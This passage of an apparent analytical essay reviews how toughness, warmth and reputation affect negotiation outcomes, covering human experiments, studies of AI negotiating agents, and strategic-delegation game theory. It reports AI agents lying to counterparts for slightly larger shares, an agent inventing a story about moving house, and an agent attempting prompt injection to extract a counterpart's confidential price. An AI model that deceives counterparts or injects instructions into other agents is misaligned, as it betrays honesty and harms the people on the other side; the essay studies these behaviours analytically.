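The laboratory result is larger. Pairs of strangers negotiated the price of an antique sugar bowl by text chat, and every buyer opened at $250. The researchers analyzed 70 of the 98 pairs, dropping the rest because of software failures or because they had not followed instructions. Tough buyers paid $347 on average and warm buyers $397. Buyers earned a bonus for every $10 below $500 and sellers for every $10 above $300, so each pair was in effect dividing $200. Tough buyers took about 77% of that and warm buyers about 51%.

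The gap appeared almost immediately. Sellers answered the same $250 offer with an average counteroffer of $414 when the wording was firm and $471 when it was warm. Jeong and colleagues think politeness makes a buyer seem dependent on the seller, and outside raters did judge the tough buyers' first messages more dominant.

Being tough did not seem to hurt buyers socially. Sellers reported about the same enjoyment and satisfaction with tough and warm buyers, and were about as willing to have either as a partner in a later negotiation. When other people guessed which of two buyers had got the better deal, they were right 73% of the time if they picked the tough message and 33% if they picked the warm one.

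Critics have accused Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, of using falsified data in other work. The other three state that she did not collect the data for any of the paper's studies, in their entry on Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators describe the origin of their joint data. One of them, Michael Yeomans, announced an independent audit in November 2023.

### Why a firm message won and a tough label lost

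The sugar-bowl buyers negotiated only over price, so they could not lose anything by discouraging openness. In a negotiation over several issues, the counterpart has useful information to withhold. Even so, a tough negotiator can gain more from a smaller surplus. Suppose the shares from the sugar-bowl experiment carried over to the sale with fast delivery. A warm negotiator who finds the surplus of 50 and takes 51% of it gains about 26. A tough one who misses fast delivery and takes 77% of the remaining 40 gains about 31. On these numbers, the tough negotiator gains more unless toughness destroys more than a third of the surplus.

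Jeong and colleagues raise the same possibility, that warmth helps to enlarge the surplus but hurts when the parties divide it. They point out that many earlier experiments gave both members of a pair the same instructions and measured their joint result, so they don't show who gained. The strongest evidence against toughness in Tinsley and colleagues' experiment is therefore that the experienced negotiators lost their advantage. If they had kept it, they might still have come out ahead with a smaller total.

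Timing also matters. A seller on Craigslist knew nothing about the buyer except the message, and had to decide on a price before he could form much of a view of the buyer. The warned novices were suspicious before the first email and could plan around their suspicions. A firm message also hints that the buyer may not go much higher, whereas advance word that a negotiator is good at claiming value mostly concerns his motives and skill.

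Firm wording may work as a hint only because most people don't write that way. In Jeong and colleagues' first study, 74% of those told to be warm said their message was about as nice as one they would have written anyway, compared with 30% of those told to be tough. If every buyer wrote firmly, sellers would probably learn to give it less weight, as they do with any claim a buyer can make without giving anything up.

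Randomly assigned labels isolate the effect of a belief, because nothing else distinguishes the people who carry them. But a negotiator who has earned a reputation for toughness has walked away from deals, and her counterparts may know it. The lawyers in Schneider's survey had earned their reputations, but the effects of reputation there cannot be separated from those of skill and manners.

None of this research tests a public record of refusing offers, which the theory of stubbornness describes. Fehr and Fischbacher's ultimatum games come closer, since responders demanded more when proposers could see what they had accepted before. But the players were again dividing a fixed sum, 10 units of money, so the games cannot show how much such a record might reduce joint gains.

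### How loosely a reputation follows conduct

Negotiators can choose their reputation only if their conduct shapes it. *The Origins of Reputation* (Anderson and Shirako, 2007) tested whether it does, using business students in negotiation classes. In the first study, 80 students each negotiated with four different classmates over four weeks, for a total of 160 negotiations. After each one, the students rated how much their counterpart had considered both sides' interests and behaved in a trustworthy way. At the end, they named the most trustworthy negotiators in the class, the most gentle-hearted, and those they would want on their own side.

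Counterparts' ratings of a student's behaviour, averaged over the four weeks, had a correlation of 0.29 with the student's reputation for cooperation, which accounts for about 8% of the differences in reputation. Behaviour in any single week did not reliably predict reputation. Students who behaved cooperatively one week were hardly more likely than others to do so the next.

The share of the surplus that a student won had no detectable effect on this reputation (the correlation was −0.04), even though the class could see everyone's results on a whiteboard. Taking a large share did not give students a bad reputation, at least when their counterparts had no complaint about how they took it. In two of the three exercises that allowed joint gains, students who found more of these gains had better reputations, but the relationship was weak.

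In two further studies, each of a single class of 39, the researchers measured each student's visibility by how well classmates knew her at the start of the course. In the first class, better-known students received more nominations of every kind, with correlations of 0.42 for cooperation and 0.30 for selfishness.

In the other class, behaving one standard deviation less cooperatively than average brought a well-known student almost four extra nominations for selfishness, but a little-known student practically none. This assumes that Anderson and Shirako's coefficients are in standard deviations, as they appear to be. With so few students, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the difference between the two kinds of student was statistically significant.

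News of bad conduct also spread further. A student whose behaviour was one point more cooperative on a seven-point scale gained about 1.4 nominations for cooperation, only a quarter of them from classmates relying on hearsay. A student whose behaviour was one point less cooperative gained about 3.4 nominations for selfishness, nearly half of them from hearsay. The Program on Negotiation adds that a good reputation is easier to damage than a bad one is to repair, since people tend to dismiss new information that conflicts with their first impression.

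These nominations, too, mix toughness with dishonesty. In that last class, a student counted as selfish if classmates named her among the most ruthless, the most aggressive, or the most likely to stretch ethical boundaries. Someone who held out for 90 and told the truth would have received the same mark as someone who invented a rival bid. The ratings of behaviour have the same fault, because they average trustworthiness with concern for the other side's interests. Anderson and Shirako therefore show that disagreeable conduct can affect a well-known negotiator's reputation, but not whether her classmates minded the hard bargaining or the lies.

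## What toughness and deception have earned AI negotiators

Researchers studying AI agents can separate hard bargaining from lying more easily than Anderson and Shirako could, because they can check an agent's claims against its private instructions. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues compared how many lies each side told with what it won. Two experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bear on toughness because some of the agents were instructed to bargain hard.

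### Thirteen models, three cases

Zhu and colleagues started with 326 chat models and kept 13 that passed tests of basic competence. All 13 date from 2025 and now have successors. Each model negotiated with every other model in three cases. In the first, a recruiter and a candidate settle the terms of a job. In the second, two parties negotiate a licence in which some payments depend on a later approval. The third concerns only the price of a service. The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds, and if they reach no deal, each gets its outside option. Every pair played each case 12 times, with each model taking each role six times.

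GPT-5, which had both sides' private instructions, counted the lies. GPT-5.2 gave each negotiator the reputation score out of 100 described earlier, based only on the transcript and the names of the roles.

### More lies, slightly larger shares

Zhu and colleagues then analysed 3,270 deals from the job and licence cases in which both sides gained something. They estimated how a negotiator's share changes with the gap between its lie rate and its counterpart's, and with the gap between their reputation scores. They controlled for which two models were negotiating, so in effect the analysis compares a model's deals with other deals by the same model.

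Negotiators that lied more than their counterparts took more of the surplus, about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the gap. Negotiators judged to have better reputations than their counterparts took less, about 1.8 points for each standard deviation increase in that gap. Both associations were statistically significant (*p* = 0.001 for each).

These are small amounts. One standard deviation is 0.575 lies per message, or three or four more lies than the other side over a full six-round negotiation. In the sale with a surplus of 40, the extra 1.9 points are worth about 0.75, so each additional lie would raise a price of 80 to about 80.20.

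The lies may not have earned even that much. An agent pushing for a better deal may both invent a rival bid and make larger demands, and the demands could be what moves the price. The analysis has no separate measure of firmness, such as the size of the opening demand or the number of refusals.

The reputation result may come closer to measuring toughness. Since the analysis already accounts for lies, the reputation score mostly adds other behavior the judge marks down, including ultimatums, one-sided demands, unexplained refusals and rudeness. If so, pressing the other side hard earned about as much as lying did. But the causation could also run the other way, because the judge gives credit for acknowledging the other side's costs and for trading concessions, and a negotiator who is giving in tends to do both.

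The analysis also leaves out every negotiation that ended without a deal, where toughness and detected lies would do the most damage. Suppose a model that closes 93% of its negotiations with an even split bargains harder and gains 1.8 points of share in each deal. If its agreement rate fell to 90%, it would have gained almost nothing overall.

The measurements are noisy. Eight language models that judged the same transcripts agreed only weakly about lies and moderately about reputation. Two people scored 96 of the transcripts, and their lie counts had a correlation of 0.76 with GPT-5's but only 0.25 with Claude Opus 4.5's. Random errors in counting lies usually weaken the measured relationship, so the true link between lying and share could be somewhat larger than 1.9 points.

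### The models that lied most had the better reputations

A principal choosing between models instead needs to know how each model's average share relates to its average conduct. The table gives Zhu and colleagues' averages for the job and licence cases where the models had no planning aid.

| Model | Share of surplus | Lies per message | Judged reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59% | 0.23 | 66 |
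| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 0.48 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 0.20 | 67 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55% | 0.16 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 0.23 | 64 |
| Grok 4 | 52% | 0.07 | 62 |
| Grok 3 | 50% | 0.08 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 0.33 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 0.14 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 0.31 | 65 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 45% | 0.03 | 57 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 42% | 0.14 | 57 |
| o4-mini | 37% | 0.06 | 57 |

Across these 13 models, a better reputation goes with a larger share, with a correlation of about 0.74. This is compatible with the earlier result, which compared deals by the same model. A capable model earns a better reputation by writing clear, courteous messages and finding trades that help both sides, and it also wins more. In deals where it pressures the other side, it wins a little more than usual and its reputation score is a little worse.

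Lying also correlates with a better reputation here, at about 0.77. Grok 3 Mini told about one lie per 30 messages and has one of the three lowest scores, while GPT-5.2 told one per three messages and has the highest. This is probably because the reputation judge couldn't see the private instructions. If a recruiter invents a salary cap and sticks to it, the transcript shows a consistent, well-explained position. A real counterpart couldn't see the instructions either, so the score may fairly reflect what a stranger would think after one negotiation, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent tells the truth.

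The judge also seems to slightly favour models from its own developer. Zhu and colleagues found that OpenAI's models rated other OpenAI models about one point higher than the rest of the panel did. This hardly changes the overall ranking, but GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro by only one point.

The correlation between lying and share of the surplus is weaker, at about 0.47, and with 13 models that could be chance. Grok 4 told one lie in about 15 messages and took slightly more than half the surplus. GPT-4.1 lied more than four times as often and took less. But Grok 3 Mini lied even less often than Grok 4 and won only 45%, so the more honest models did not always do well either.

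### When only the price is at stake

Most models lied more in the case that concerned only a price. The rate for o4-mini rose from 0.06 lies per message to 0.47, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0.23 to 0.50, but Gemini 3 Pro's halved, from 0.48 to 0.24. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator with only one number to argue about has to rely on stories about costs, urgency and other quotes, which the counterpart cannot check.

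Lying doesn't seem to have helped much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied more than any other model in this case and took 42% of the surplus, one of the smallest shares. GPT-5 was the most successful, taking 63% while lying slightly less than the average model.

Zhu and colleagues also reran every case with a planning aid, which changed how much some models lied. With the aid, GPT-4.1 went from 0.38 lies per message to 0.62 in the price case, and its share fell from 52% to 46%. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0.36 to 0.23, and its share rose from 45% to 49%. Grok 4 lied slightly more and gained almost three points. Changes in lying therefore don't consistently predict changes in share, although the aid also altered much else about how the models bargained, and their opponents had it too.

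### Agents that cannot walk away

A tough agent has to be able to leave without a deal, and many models could not do this reliably. Before choosing the 13, Zhu and colleagues gave 232 models a case about buying a site in which every possible agreement broke a firm requirement of one side or the other. Two copies of each model played it six times. Of the 232 models, 149 ended without a deal every time, and the other 83, more than a third, failed to do so at least once.

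Some of the final 13 models also accepted deals worse than their own outside option. In the job and licence cases, 93% of ERNIE 4.5's deals met its outside option, as did 96% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 97% of Grok 3's and GPT-4.1's. The figure was at least 99% for each of the remaining models.

Zhu and colleagues think these models may be too eager to close, but poor arithmetic looks at least as likely an explanation. After each of these negotiations, the agent had to report what the deal was worth to it. GPT-4.1 got this right 5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Grok 3 15% and ERNIE 4.5 45%, while the other nine models were each right at least 80% of the time. An agent that cannot work out the value of an offer cannot determine whether it has reached its reservation price, however willing it is to hold out.

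An agent could take a large share without losing many deals. GPT-5 took the largest average share across all three cases, 58%, and reached agreement 96% of the time. ERNIE 4.5 took 40% and failed to reach a deal in about one in five negotiations.

### GPT-5 against business students

People who had just completed a semester-long negotiation course also bargained with GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues analysed 68 sessions in which the students sold a property to GPT-5. GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus, equivalent to our buyer getting the item for 76 instead of 80. In 40 sessions of a job negotiation with several issues, for which the students had received special coaching, the students took 54%, and the difference from an even split could easily be chance.

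In half of the property sessions, GPT-5 had the planning aid, which includes instructions for firm bargaining. Before each message, the model privately notes both sides' offers and what the other side seems to care about, then writes a plan. The instructions tell it to open with a strong demand, resist if the counterpart retreats from its best offer so far, and trade things it values little for things it values more. GPT-5's average share against the students was slightly higher with the aid, but the difference was not statistically significant.

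The aid helped weaker models more when there were several issues to trade. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated a job offer, they found 80% of the largest possible joint surplus without the aid and 90% with it. Pairs of students found 87%. Judged reputations also rose, by three points for Claude Opus 4.5 and two for GPT-5. Agents told to start high and give ground slowly could therefore still find joint gains when the same instructions made them look for what the other side wanted. The novices who heard that their counterpart was tough had no such prompting, and they created less value.

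### Principals who asked for a hard bargainer

*PieArena* uses invented cases, while Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade the real belongings of 69 employees in its San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend and traded on its employee's behalf in a shared channel on Slack, a workplace messaging system, where nobody could intervene. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but participants exchanged goods for only one of them, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

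Some participants asked for a pleasant agent because they would be dealing with colleagues. Others wanted the opposite, including one who told Claude to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Items from aggressive sellers were 5 percentage points more likely to sell, but a difference at least that large would turn up 43% of the time if the instructions had no effect (*p* = 0.43). Their items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After allowing for this, the difference was about $1 and no longer significant (*p* = 0.28). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, a difference that was also not significant (*p* = 0.78).

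Anthropic concludes, somewhat more firmly than its data support, that people who asked for aggression did not sell more, charge more or pay less. The *p*-value implies a margin of error of almost $4 either way on the estimate for buyers, so aggressive instructions could have saved a buyer $3 an item without the experiment detecting it. That would be a large effect in a market where the median price was $12.

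Controlling for the asking price is also a problem, because naming a high price is one way to be tough. If aggressive people got $6 more because they asked for more, part of that $6 may have come from toughness, or they may have owned better things. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because participants chose their own instructions. The $1 figure is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's footnote describes the quantity behind it as the fraction of the gap between asking and minimum price that the agent captured, which would not be in dollars.

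In two of the four markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, with even odds. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. One woman sold her broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented her and for $38 when Haiku did.

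The bike buyer's agent advertised that it had up to $100 to spend, which nearly revealed its reservation price. The seller's agent, running on Opus, asked for only $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. A tough seller would have started at $100. Most of these agents were probably bargaining gently, and Anthropic notes that it had not made the market especially competitive. Aggressive instructions might matter more among agents that bargain harder.

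Participants rated deals made by Opus and Haiku almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Like the business students who took large shares without harming their reputations, an Opus agent could take more from a colleague without the deal seeming unfair.

The agents also said false things unprompted. One, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks the model was playing the part of a person on the internet. The story won no better terms, and the model may not have meant to deceive. But a counterpart who learned that the story was invented might reasonably put less trust in what the agent said about, for example, the condition of a bike.

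### Ruthless book traders

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel that September. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open trading floor. The participants also ranked ten books themselves, which let Anthropic score how well the agents had done for them. Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected the results more than the instructions did.

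*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, describes Anthropic's work on negotiating agents, which involved 201 participants. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from Haiku to Opus raised the score by roughly 0.12, about six times as much. If the scale were spaced evenly over a ranking of ten books, 0.12 would be about one place in the ranking and 0.02 about a fifth of a place.

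NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, adds that the cooperative agents sometimes took a book their principal liked less so that everybody would get one. Some of the 0.02 gap may therefore be a loss to the principals of cooperative agents rather than a gain that ruthlessness created. If ruthless agents gained 0.01 and cooperative ones lost 0.01, the gap would be 0.02 and the total unchanged. The gap would disappear if everyone sent a ruthless agent.

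Toughness can gain an agent little in a book swap, because each person has one book to offer and there is no price to negotiate. An agent that holds out can't win a larger share of the same deal, and if it finds no better swap, both sides lose. An agent also needs to know which books are worth holding out for. After a five-minute chat, the agents' rankings of the books agreed with their principals' on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to this lack of information rather than to how the agents traded. A ruthless agent that knows this little about its principal's tastes will sometimes hold out for the wrong book.

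### Warm agents and a new kind of trick

Michelle Vaccaro ran the largest experiment on bargaining style. Colliander reports that she had AI agents conduct more than 180,000 negotiations over things like employment and rental contracts. According to MIT Sloan, where she did the research, warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that warmth may help to enlarge a surplus even if it hurts in dividing one. That could explain why this result differs from the book exchange and from their own finding that warm buyers paid more, since a contract with several terms offers more joint gains than a used phone does. Warm agents may also close more deals. An agent can be both warm and tough, like Schneider's friendly negotiator who won't move on the delivery date. Comparing warm agents with cold and ruthless ones therefore shows that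 an unpleasant manner hurts results, but it is much weaker evidence about refusing to concede.

Vaccaro's agents also used a form of deception with no close human equivalent. One tried to get confidential information out of its counterpart through prompt injection, which means placing text in a message that the receiving model may mistake for instructions from its own principal. A successful injection exposes the information that an honest but reserved agent tries to keep private.

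A lie count like the one in *PieArena* would probably miss prompt injection, because its judge checks for false claims and an embedded command to reveal the lowest acceptable price need not contain one. The command is still deceptive under the definition used here, because it implies that it comes from someone entitled to give it.

### One deal's manner and a record that lasts

These experiments all measured how an agent's conduct in a negotiation affected the result of that same negotiation. The counterpart had no record of what the agent had done elsewhere, so the experiments did not test whether a reputation benefits an agent.

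This applies even to the judged reputation in *PieArena*. The judge scores reputation after the talks end, and later counterparts see neither the score nor how the negotiator behaved. The lower score that went with the 1.8 points therefore could not hurt a negotiator in later deals.

*Project Deal* came closer, because the agents kept their principals' names and made their offers in a shared channel. A buyer's agent could perhaps have seen that a seller had already refused three offers. But Anthropic reports comparisons only between models and between instructions, not how an agent's earlier deals affected its later ones. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, models remembered whether a rival had acted as it signalled, but each record stayed within a single pair and the models were not bargaining over a price.

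The missing experiment would be easy to run by applying Fehr and Fischbacher's comparison of games with and without a visible history to the negotiations in *PieArena*. Half of the models would be shown how often their opponent had walked away and how many lies it had told in earlier cases, and the rest would be shown nothing. If toughness works as Abreu and Gul describe, the informed models should make better offers to opponents that had often walked away. If openness depends on trust, the informed models should reveal less to known liars, and the two sides should find fewer gains from trading across issues.

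The gains from lying in *PieArena* are small enough that even a slight risk of such a cost could outweigh them. Suppose three or four extra lies in the sale earn the seller about 0.75, and being caught loses her one later deal worth 20. Lying then benefits her only if the chance of being caught is below about 4%.

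## Which reputation a principal would choose for its agent

Before the talks begin, a principal can decide how its agent will bargain. In the sale with a surplus of 40, a seller who negotiates for herself might settle at 80 and gain 20. If she instead sends an agent that cannot accept less than 84, and the buyer knows this, he has to choose between gaining 16 and gaining nothing. He pays 84, and she gains 24.

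Economists call this strategic delegation. In 1987 Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied it to company owners, who choose how to pay their managers. Suppose two firms sell the same product, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units and earns 400. Now suppose one owner pays her manager partly on sales, so that he acts as if a unit cost only 25, and the rival firm knows this. He makes 30 units, the rival cuts back to 15, and the owner earns 450 while the rival earns 225.

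The rival owner can do the same. If each picks the best pay scheme given the other's, both managers act as if a unit cost 28, both make 24 units, and each owner earns 288 instead of 400. Fershtman and Judd also found that when firms compete by setting prices, owners instead want managers who keep prices up, because a rival tends to respond to a high price by raising its own.

The seller's plan to get 84 works only if the buyer learns her agent's instructions, she can't secretly change them, he has nowhere better to buy, and he hasn't sent a tough agent of his own.

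### Instructions that the buyer cannot see

Suppose the buyer sees only the agent's messages, and let *q* be the chance he gives that the agent can't come down from 84. If he refuses 84, he expects to pay 80 if the agent can come down and to get nothing if it can't. Refusing is therefore worth 20(1 − *q*) to him, and he pays 84 only if *q* is at least 20%. If *q* is 5%, he refuses. An agent with secret instructions to be tough then lets him go, and the seller loses a gain of 20 because the buyer didn't know about the instructions.

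If buyers came to believe that most agents had such instructions, and so paid 84, any seller could leave her agent free to lower the price, still collect 84 from most buyers, and do better with the few who refused. Buyers who understood this would stop paying. Michael Katz made the general argument in 1991 that a contract the other side can't see usually doesn't commit the principal to anything, because the principal will write whichever contract best suits what it expects the other side to do. There are exceptions, such as when the agent's dislike of risk affects the contract.

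An AI agent can of course announce that it has orders not to go below 84. But so can an agent without such orders.

### Overruling the agent

A buyer who has read the AI agent's instructions may still doubt that they will last. If he refuses 84 and waits, the seller would rather change the instructions and sell at 80 than lose him. She may only have to edit one line, or she can start a second agent under another name and let it accept 80.

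She could commit to her instructions by agreeing to forfeit money if she sells for less. The forfeit has to be at least 24. If it were 15, she would still prefer selling at 80 to not selling, and the buyer would know that he only had to wait.

### A buyer with another seller

Suppose some buyers can get the same item elsewhere for 82. An agent fixed at 84 loses those buyers and gains 24 from each of the others, while a flexible agent gains 20 from every buyer. The fixed agent earns more only if fewer than one buyer in six has this alternative.

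### When both sides send a tough agent

The buyer can also instruct his agent to be tough. Suppose a tough agent demands 0.6 of the surplus. Two yielding agents split the surplus equally, and a yielding agent accepts a tough agent's demand. Two tough agents get 0.4 each, as in the war of attrition between equally reputable players, where delay wastes a fifth of the surplus.

| | Buyer's agent yields | Buyer's agent is tough |
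|---|---|---|
| **Seller's agent yields** | 0.5 each | seller 0.4, buyer 0.6 |
| **Seller's agent is tough** | seller 0.6, buyer 0.4 | 0.4 each |

In this table, a tough agent never earns less than a yielding one. It earns 0.6 instead of 0.5 against a yielding opponent, and the same 0.4 as a yielding agent would against a tough opponent. But if both principals therefore choose tough agents, each gets 0.4 instead of the 0.5 they would get if both chose yielding agents.

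The tie at 0.4 breaks if a clash between two tough agents lowers each side's payoff even slightly more, for example because the item loses value or a few deals fail. Yielding then becomes the better reply to toughness, so each principal wants a tough agent only if the other doesn't send one. Suppose the extra loss is 0.05 each and neither principal knows in advance which type of agent the other will send. In the symmetric equilibrium, each sends a tough agent with probability two-thirds and expects a payoff of about 0.43.

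If tough agents can never back down, two that meet get nothing. Principals then send a tough agent only 20% of the time, each side expects 0.48, and 4% of talks fail. In this game, instructions that can't change therefore do less damage than instructions that everyone expects to give way after a wasteful delay, because the risk of no deal deters most principals who would otherwise send a tough agent.

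It also matters which principal commits first. If the seller publishes a binding minimum price of 84 before the buyer has instructed his agent, the buyer does best to send an agent that yields. Each principal therefore wants to be first, and a seller's program can commit before any buyer appears, as a shop does with fixed prices.

A reputation for honesty about quality keeps its value when the other side is also known for honesty. A seller trusted to supply a sound item isn't hurt if the buyer's agent is just as truthful about when the buyer will pay.

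Openness about one's limits is different, because a party that reveals its limit to a counterpart that doesn't can be left with none of the surplus. Each principal would like both agents to be open but fears that only its own will be.

### Hiring a lawyer known for cooperation

Litigants have the same difficulty. *Disputing Through Agents* (Gilson and Mnookin, 1994) describes two people, Able and Baker, who dispute the division of $100. Each holds some evidence that helps the other. Each can hand over everything or hide what hurts him, which forces the other to spend $15 to uncover some of it. If both disclose, each gets $50. If both hide, the judge still divides the money equally, but each is left with $35 after that expense. If only one hides, he gets $70 and the other ends up with $15. Each does better by hiding whatever the other does, so two self-interested litigants both hide and get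 $35 each instead of $50.

Two parties to a lawsuit could sign a contract to disclose everything, but a judge often couldn't tell whether one of them had broken it, because the judge knows less about each side's files than the parties do. The two will probably never sue each other again, so neither has a reputation with the other to protect.

Their lawyers do meet again, and Gilson and Mnookin suppose that some are known for conducting cases openly and that each client names a lawyer before the case starts. A client who has picked a cooperative lawyer and finds that the other side has hired a "gladiator" can switch to a gladiator at no cost. After that, neither client can change lawyers. Choosing a cooperative lawyer is therefore safe, because a client who switches still gets the $35 she would have got anyway. If both clients see this, they choose cooperative lawyers and get $50 each.

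Real lawsuits roughly fit these rules. The plaintiff's lawyer is named on the first document. Switching lawyers early costs little because the first lawyer has done hardly any work, but switching late is expensive because the client has to pay a new lawyer to learn the case.

In this account, lawyers stay cooperative because clients pay more for cooperative lawyers. A lawyer who hides evidence for one client loses that premium with all the others, so he has reason to cooperate as long as his reputation is worth more than any one client would pay him to betray it. The opposing lawyer is well placed to notice a betrayal, and she only has to tell her colleagues about it, not prove it to a judge.

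A lawyer can be cooperative in this sense and still hold out for a high settlement. *The Case for Cooperation*, from the Sedona Conference, an American legal institute, similarly describes cooperation between lawyers as candour about information and states that it "is not capitulation".

Gilson and Mnookin describe several ways the arrangement can fail. Two lawyers paid by the hour may both gain by prolonging a fight that neither client wants. A client who provides much of a lawyer's income can press him to fight aggressively. They cite an auditor that missed a huge insurance fraud at a client that paid more than 40% of the auditor's fees. At one of the largest audit firms, no client paid more than 0.5%. A large law firm is similarly hard for one client to pressure, and it has a reason to watch its lawyers. But if it pays them according to the hours they bill, each one gains from a long fight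 and bears only part of the damage to the firm's reputation.

Thomas Schelling pointed out another weakness to them. The client may rely on her own lawyer to tell her whether the other side has hired a gladiator. If the lawyer says yes, she replaces him, so he has a reason to say no.

The evidence from legal practice is mixed. Gilson and Mnookin found cooperation among some elite family lawyers in California, while commercial litigation seemed to be getting more hostile. They quote the chairman of a prestigious New York firm, who reportedly answered complaints about its conduct by saying that "clients like a law firm that's aggressive". Nearly twenty years later, Marcus (2013), in *Cooperation and Litigation*, thought American litigators might be more adversarial than ever. So many principals who could have chosen a cooperative agent seem to have preferred an aggressive one, or to have expected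 the other side to choose one.

### What law students chose

Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested the idea on 86 students at Harvard Law School. Each student picked an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against another student's agent. One agent always cooperated, one never did, and a third followed whatever mixture of moves the student wrote down. Two cooperative agents earned their students $5 each, and two uncooperative ones earned $3 each. When an uncooperative agent met a cooperative one, the uncooperative agent's student earned $7 and the other student earned $1.

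When the first choice was final, 7 of 40 students (17.5%) chose the cooperative agent. When students who chose it could switch agents after learning that their opponent had not chosen it, 35 of 46 (76%) chose it.

Croson and Mnookin also report that the share of cooperative moves rose from 39% to 80%. The 80% counts the students' initial choices. Nine students then learned that their opponent had not picked the cooperative agent, and all nine switched. By my calculation from the published numbers, about 64% of the moves the agents finally played were cooperative, and 13 of the 23 pairs cooperated throughout. The 64% is still a large improvement on 39%, and it is a fairer measure of what the students got out of the arrangement.

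The agents in this experiment had no reputations to build or lose, because the rules guaranteed how each would play. Croson and Mnookin acknowledge that they tested what follows if clients know the lawyers' reputations, can switch lawyers freely at the start and can't switch later. They did not test whether those conditions hold for real lawyers.

### A mandate that the other side can read

An agent whose behaviour is fixed and known in advance resembles a program more than a lawyer. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate (*Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals*). According to NDTV Profit, the newspaper's two sources said the company wanted to understand how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. They also said it was working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose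 users have conflicting interests. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, also reported that Anthropic is considering how insistent the agents should be. Anthropic declined to comment, so these reports rest on unnamed sources.

One proposal is a signed document that sets out what the user has asked the agent to do and the rules it must follow. Colliander likens it to a power of attorney. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, from the French technology site Clubic, compares it to the mandate in French civil law, under which a representative can act only within the powers it was given.

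Whether such a document would work as a commitment depends on who can read it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 与律所商讨 AI 代理谈判规则*, a report on a Chinese technology site, the user would sign it to confirm the assignment to the agent. That would help settle a later dispute over whether the agent had exceeded its instructions, but the signature alone would not inform the buyer. If the buyer can read in the document that the agent may accept nothing below 84, he no longer has to guess at *q*.

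A seller whose mandate tells her agent to "ask for 90, accept 70" would not want the buyer to read it. She might show only the clauses that help her, such as a minimum price or a ban on false statements. But the buyer would then draw conclusions from what she withheld, as buyers do when an agent declines only the awkward questions.

A signature also proves only that the seller signed a mandate, and she may have signed a different one since. Gilson and Mnookin's clients find it expensive to replace a lawyer halfway through a case because the new lawyer has to learn the case, but a new AI agent can read the whole file in minutes. To hold the seller to a mandate, a third party has to keep it, such as a marketplace that accepts one mandate per item and charges a penalty for changing it.

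The same tool could support openness. Each side would publish a mandate to disclose its limit to any counterpart that does the same, and would withdraw it if the other side's mandate differed. These are Gilson and Mnookin's steps, and the early ones take almost no effort with programs. An outsider would again have to enforce the ban on later changes.

Anthropic is also weighing how often an agent should consult its user during a negotiation. Frequent consultation protects users from deals they would regret, which seems worthwhile given how little Anthropic's book-trading agents knew about their principals' tastes. But it also weakens any commitment the agent makes, because a buyer who knows the agent will consult its user when talks stall has a reason to stall them. A principal could avoid this conflict by having the agent ask about everything except the price it has committed to.

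### One model for many principals

One AI model often acts for both buyer and seller, although a law firm may not represent both sides of the same dispute. In Anthropic's two marketplace experiments, Claude represented everyone. When one model acts for both sides, its developer's interest in how it bargains differs from that of any one user.

Suppose that agents meet at random with the payoffs in the two-by-two table, that a developer's agents make up a fraction *m* of the market, and that everyone else's agents yield. If the developer makes all its agents tough, its users get 0.4 when they meet each other and 0.6 otherwise, for an average of 0.6 − 0.2*m*. This is more than the 0.5 they would get from yielding agents only if *m* is below one half. With 30% of the market, users of tough agents get 0.54, and with 70% they get only 0.46. If everyone else's agents are tough instead, the developer's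 users do better with yielding agents at any market share, because they get 0.4 from outsiders either way but 0.5 rather than 0.4 from each other.

Whatever the developer's share, an agent that is tough for one user alone gets her 0.6 from every counterpart that yields. She will therefore ask for toughness even when the developer's users would be better off on average if nobody could have it.

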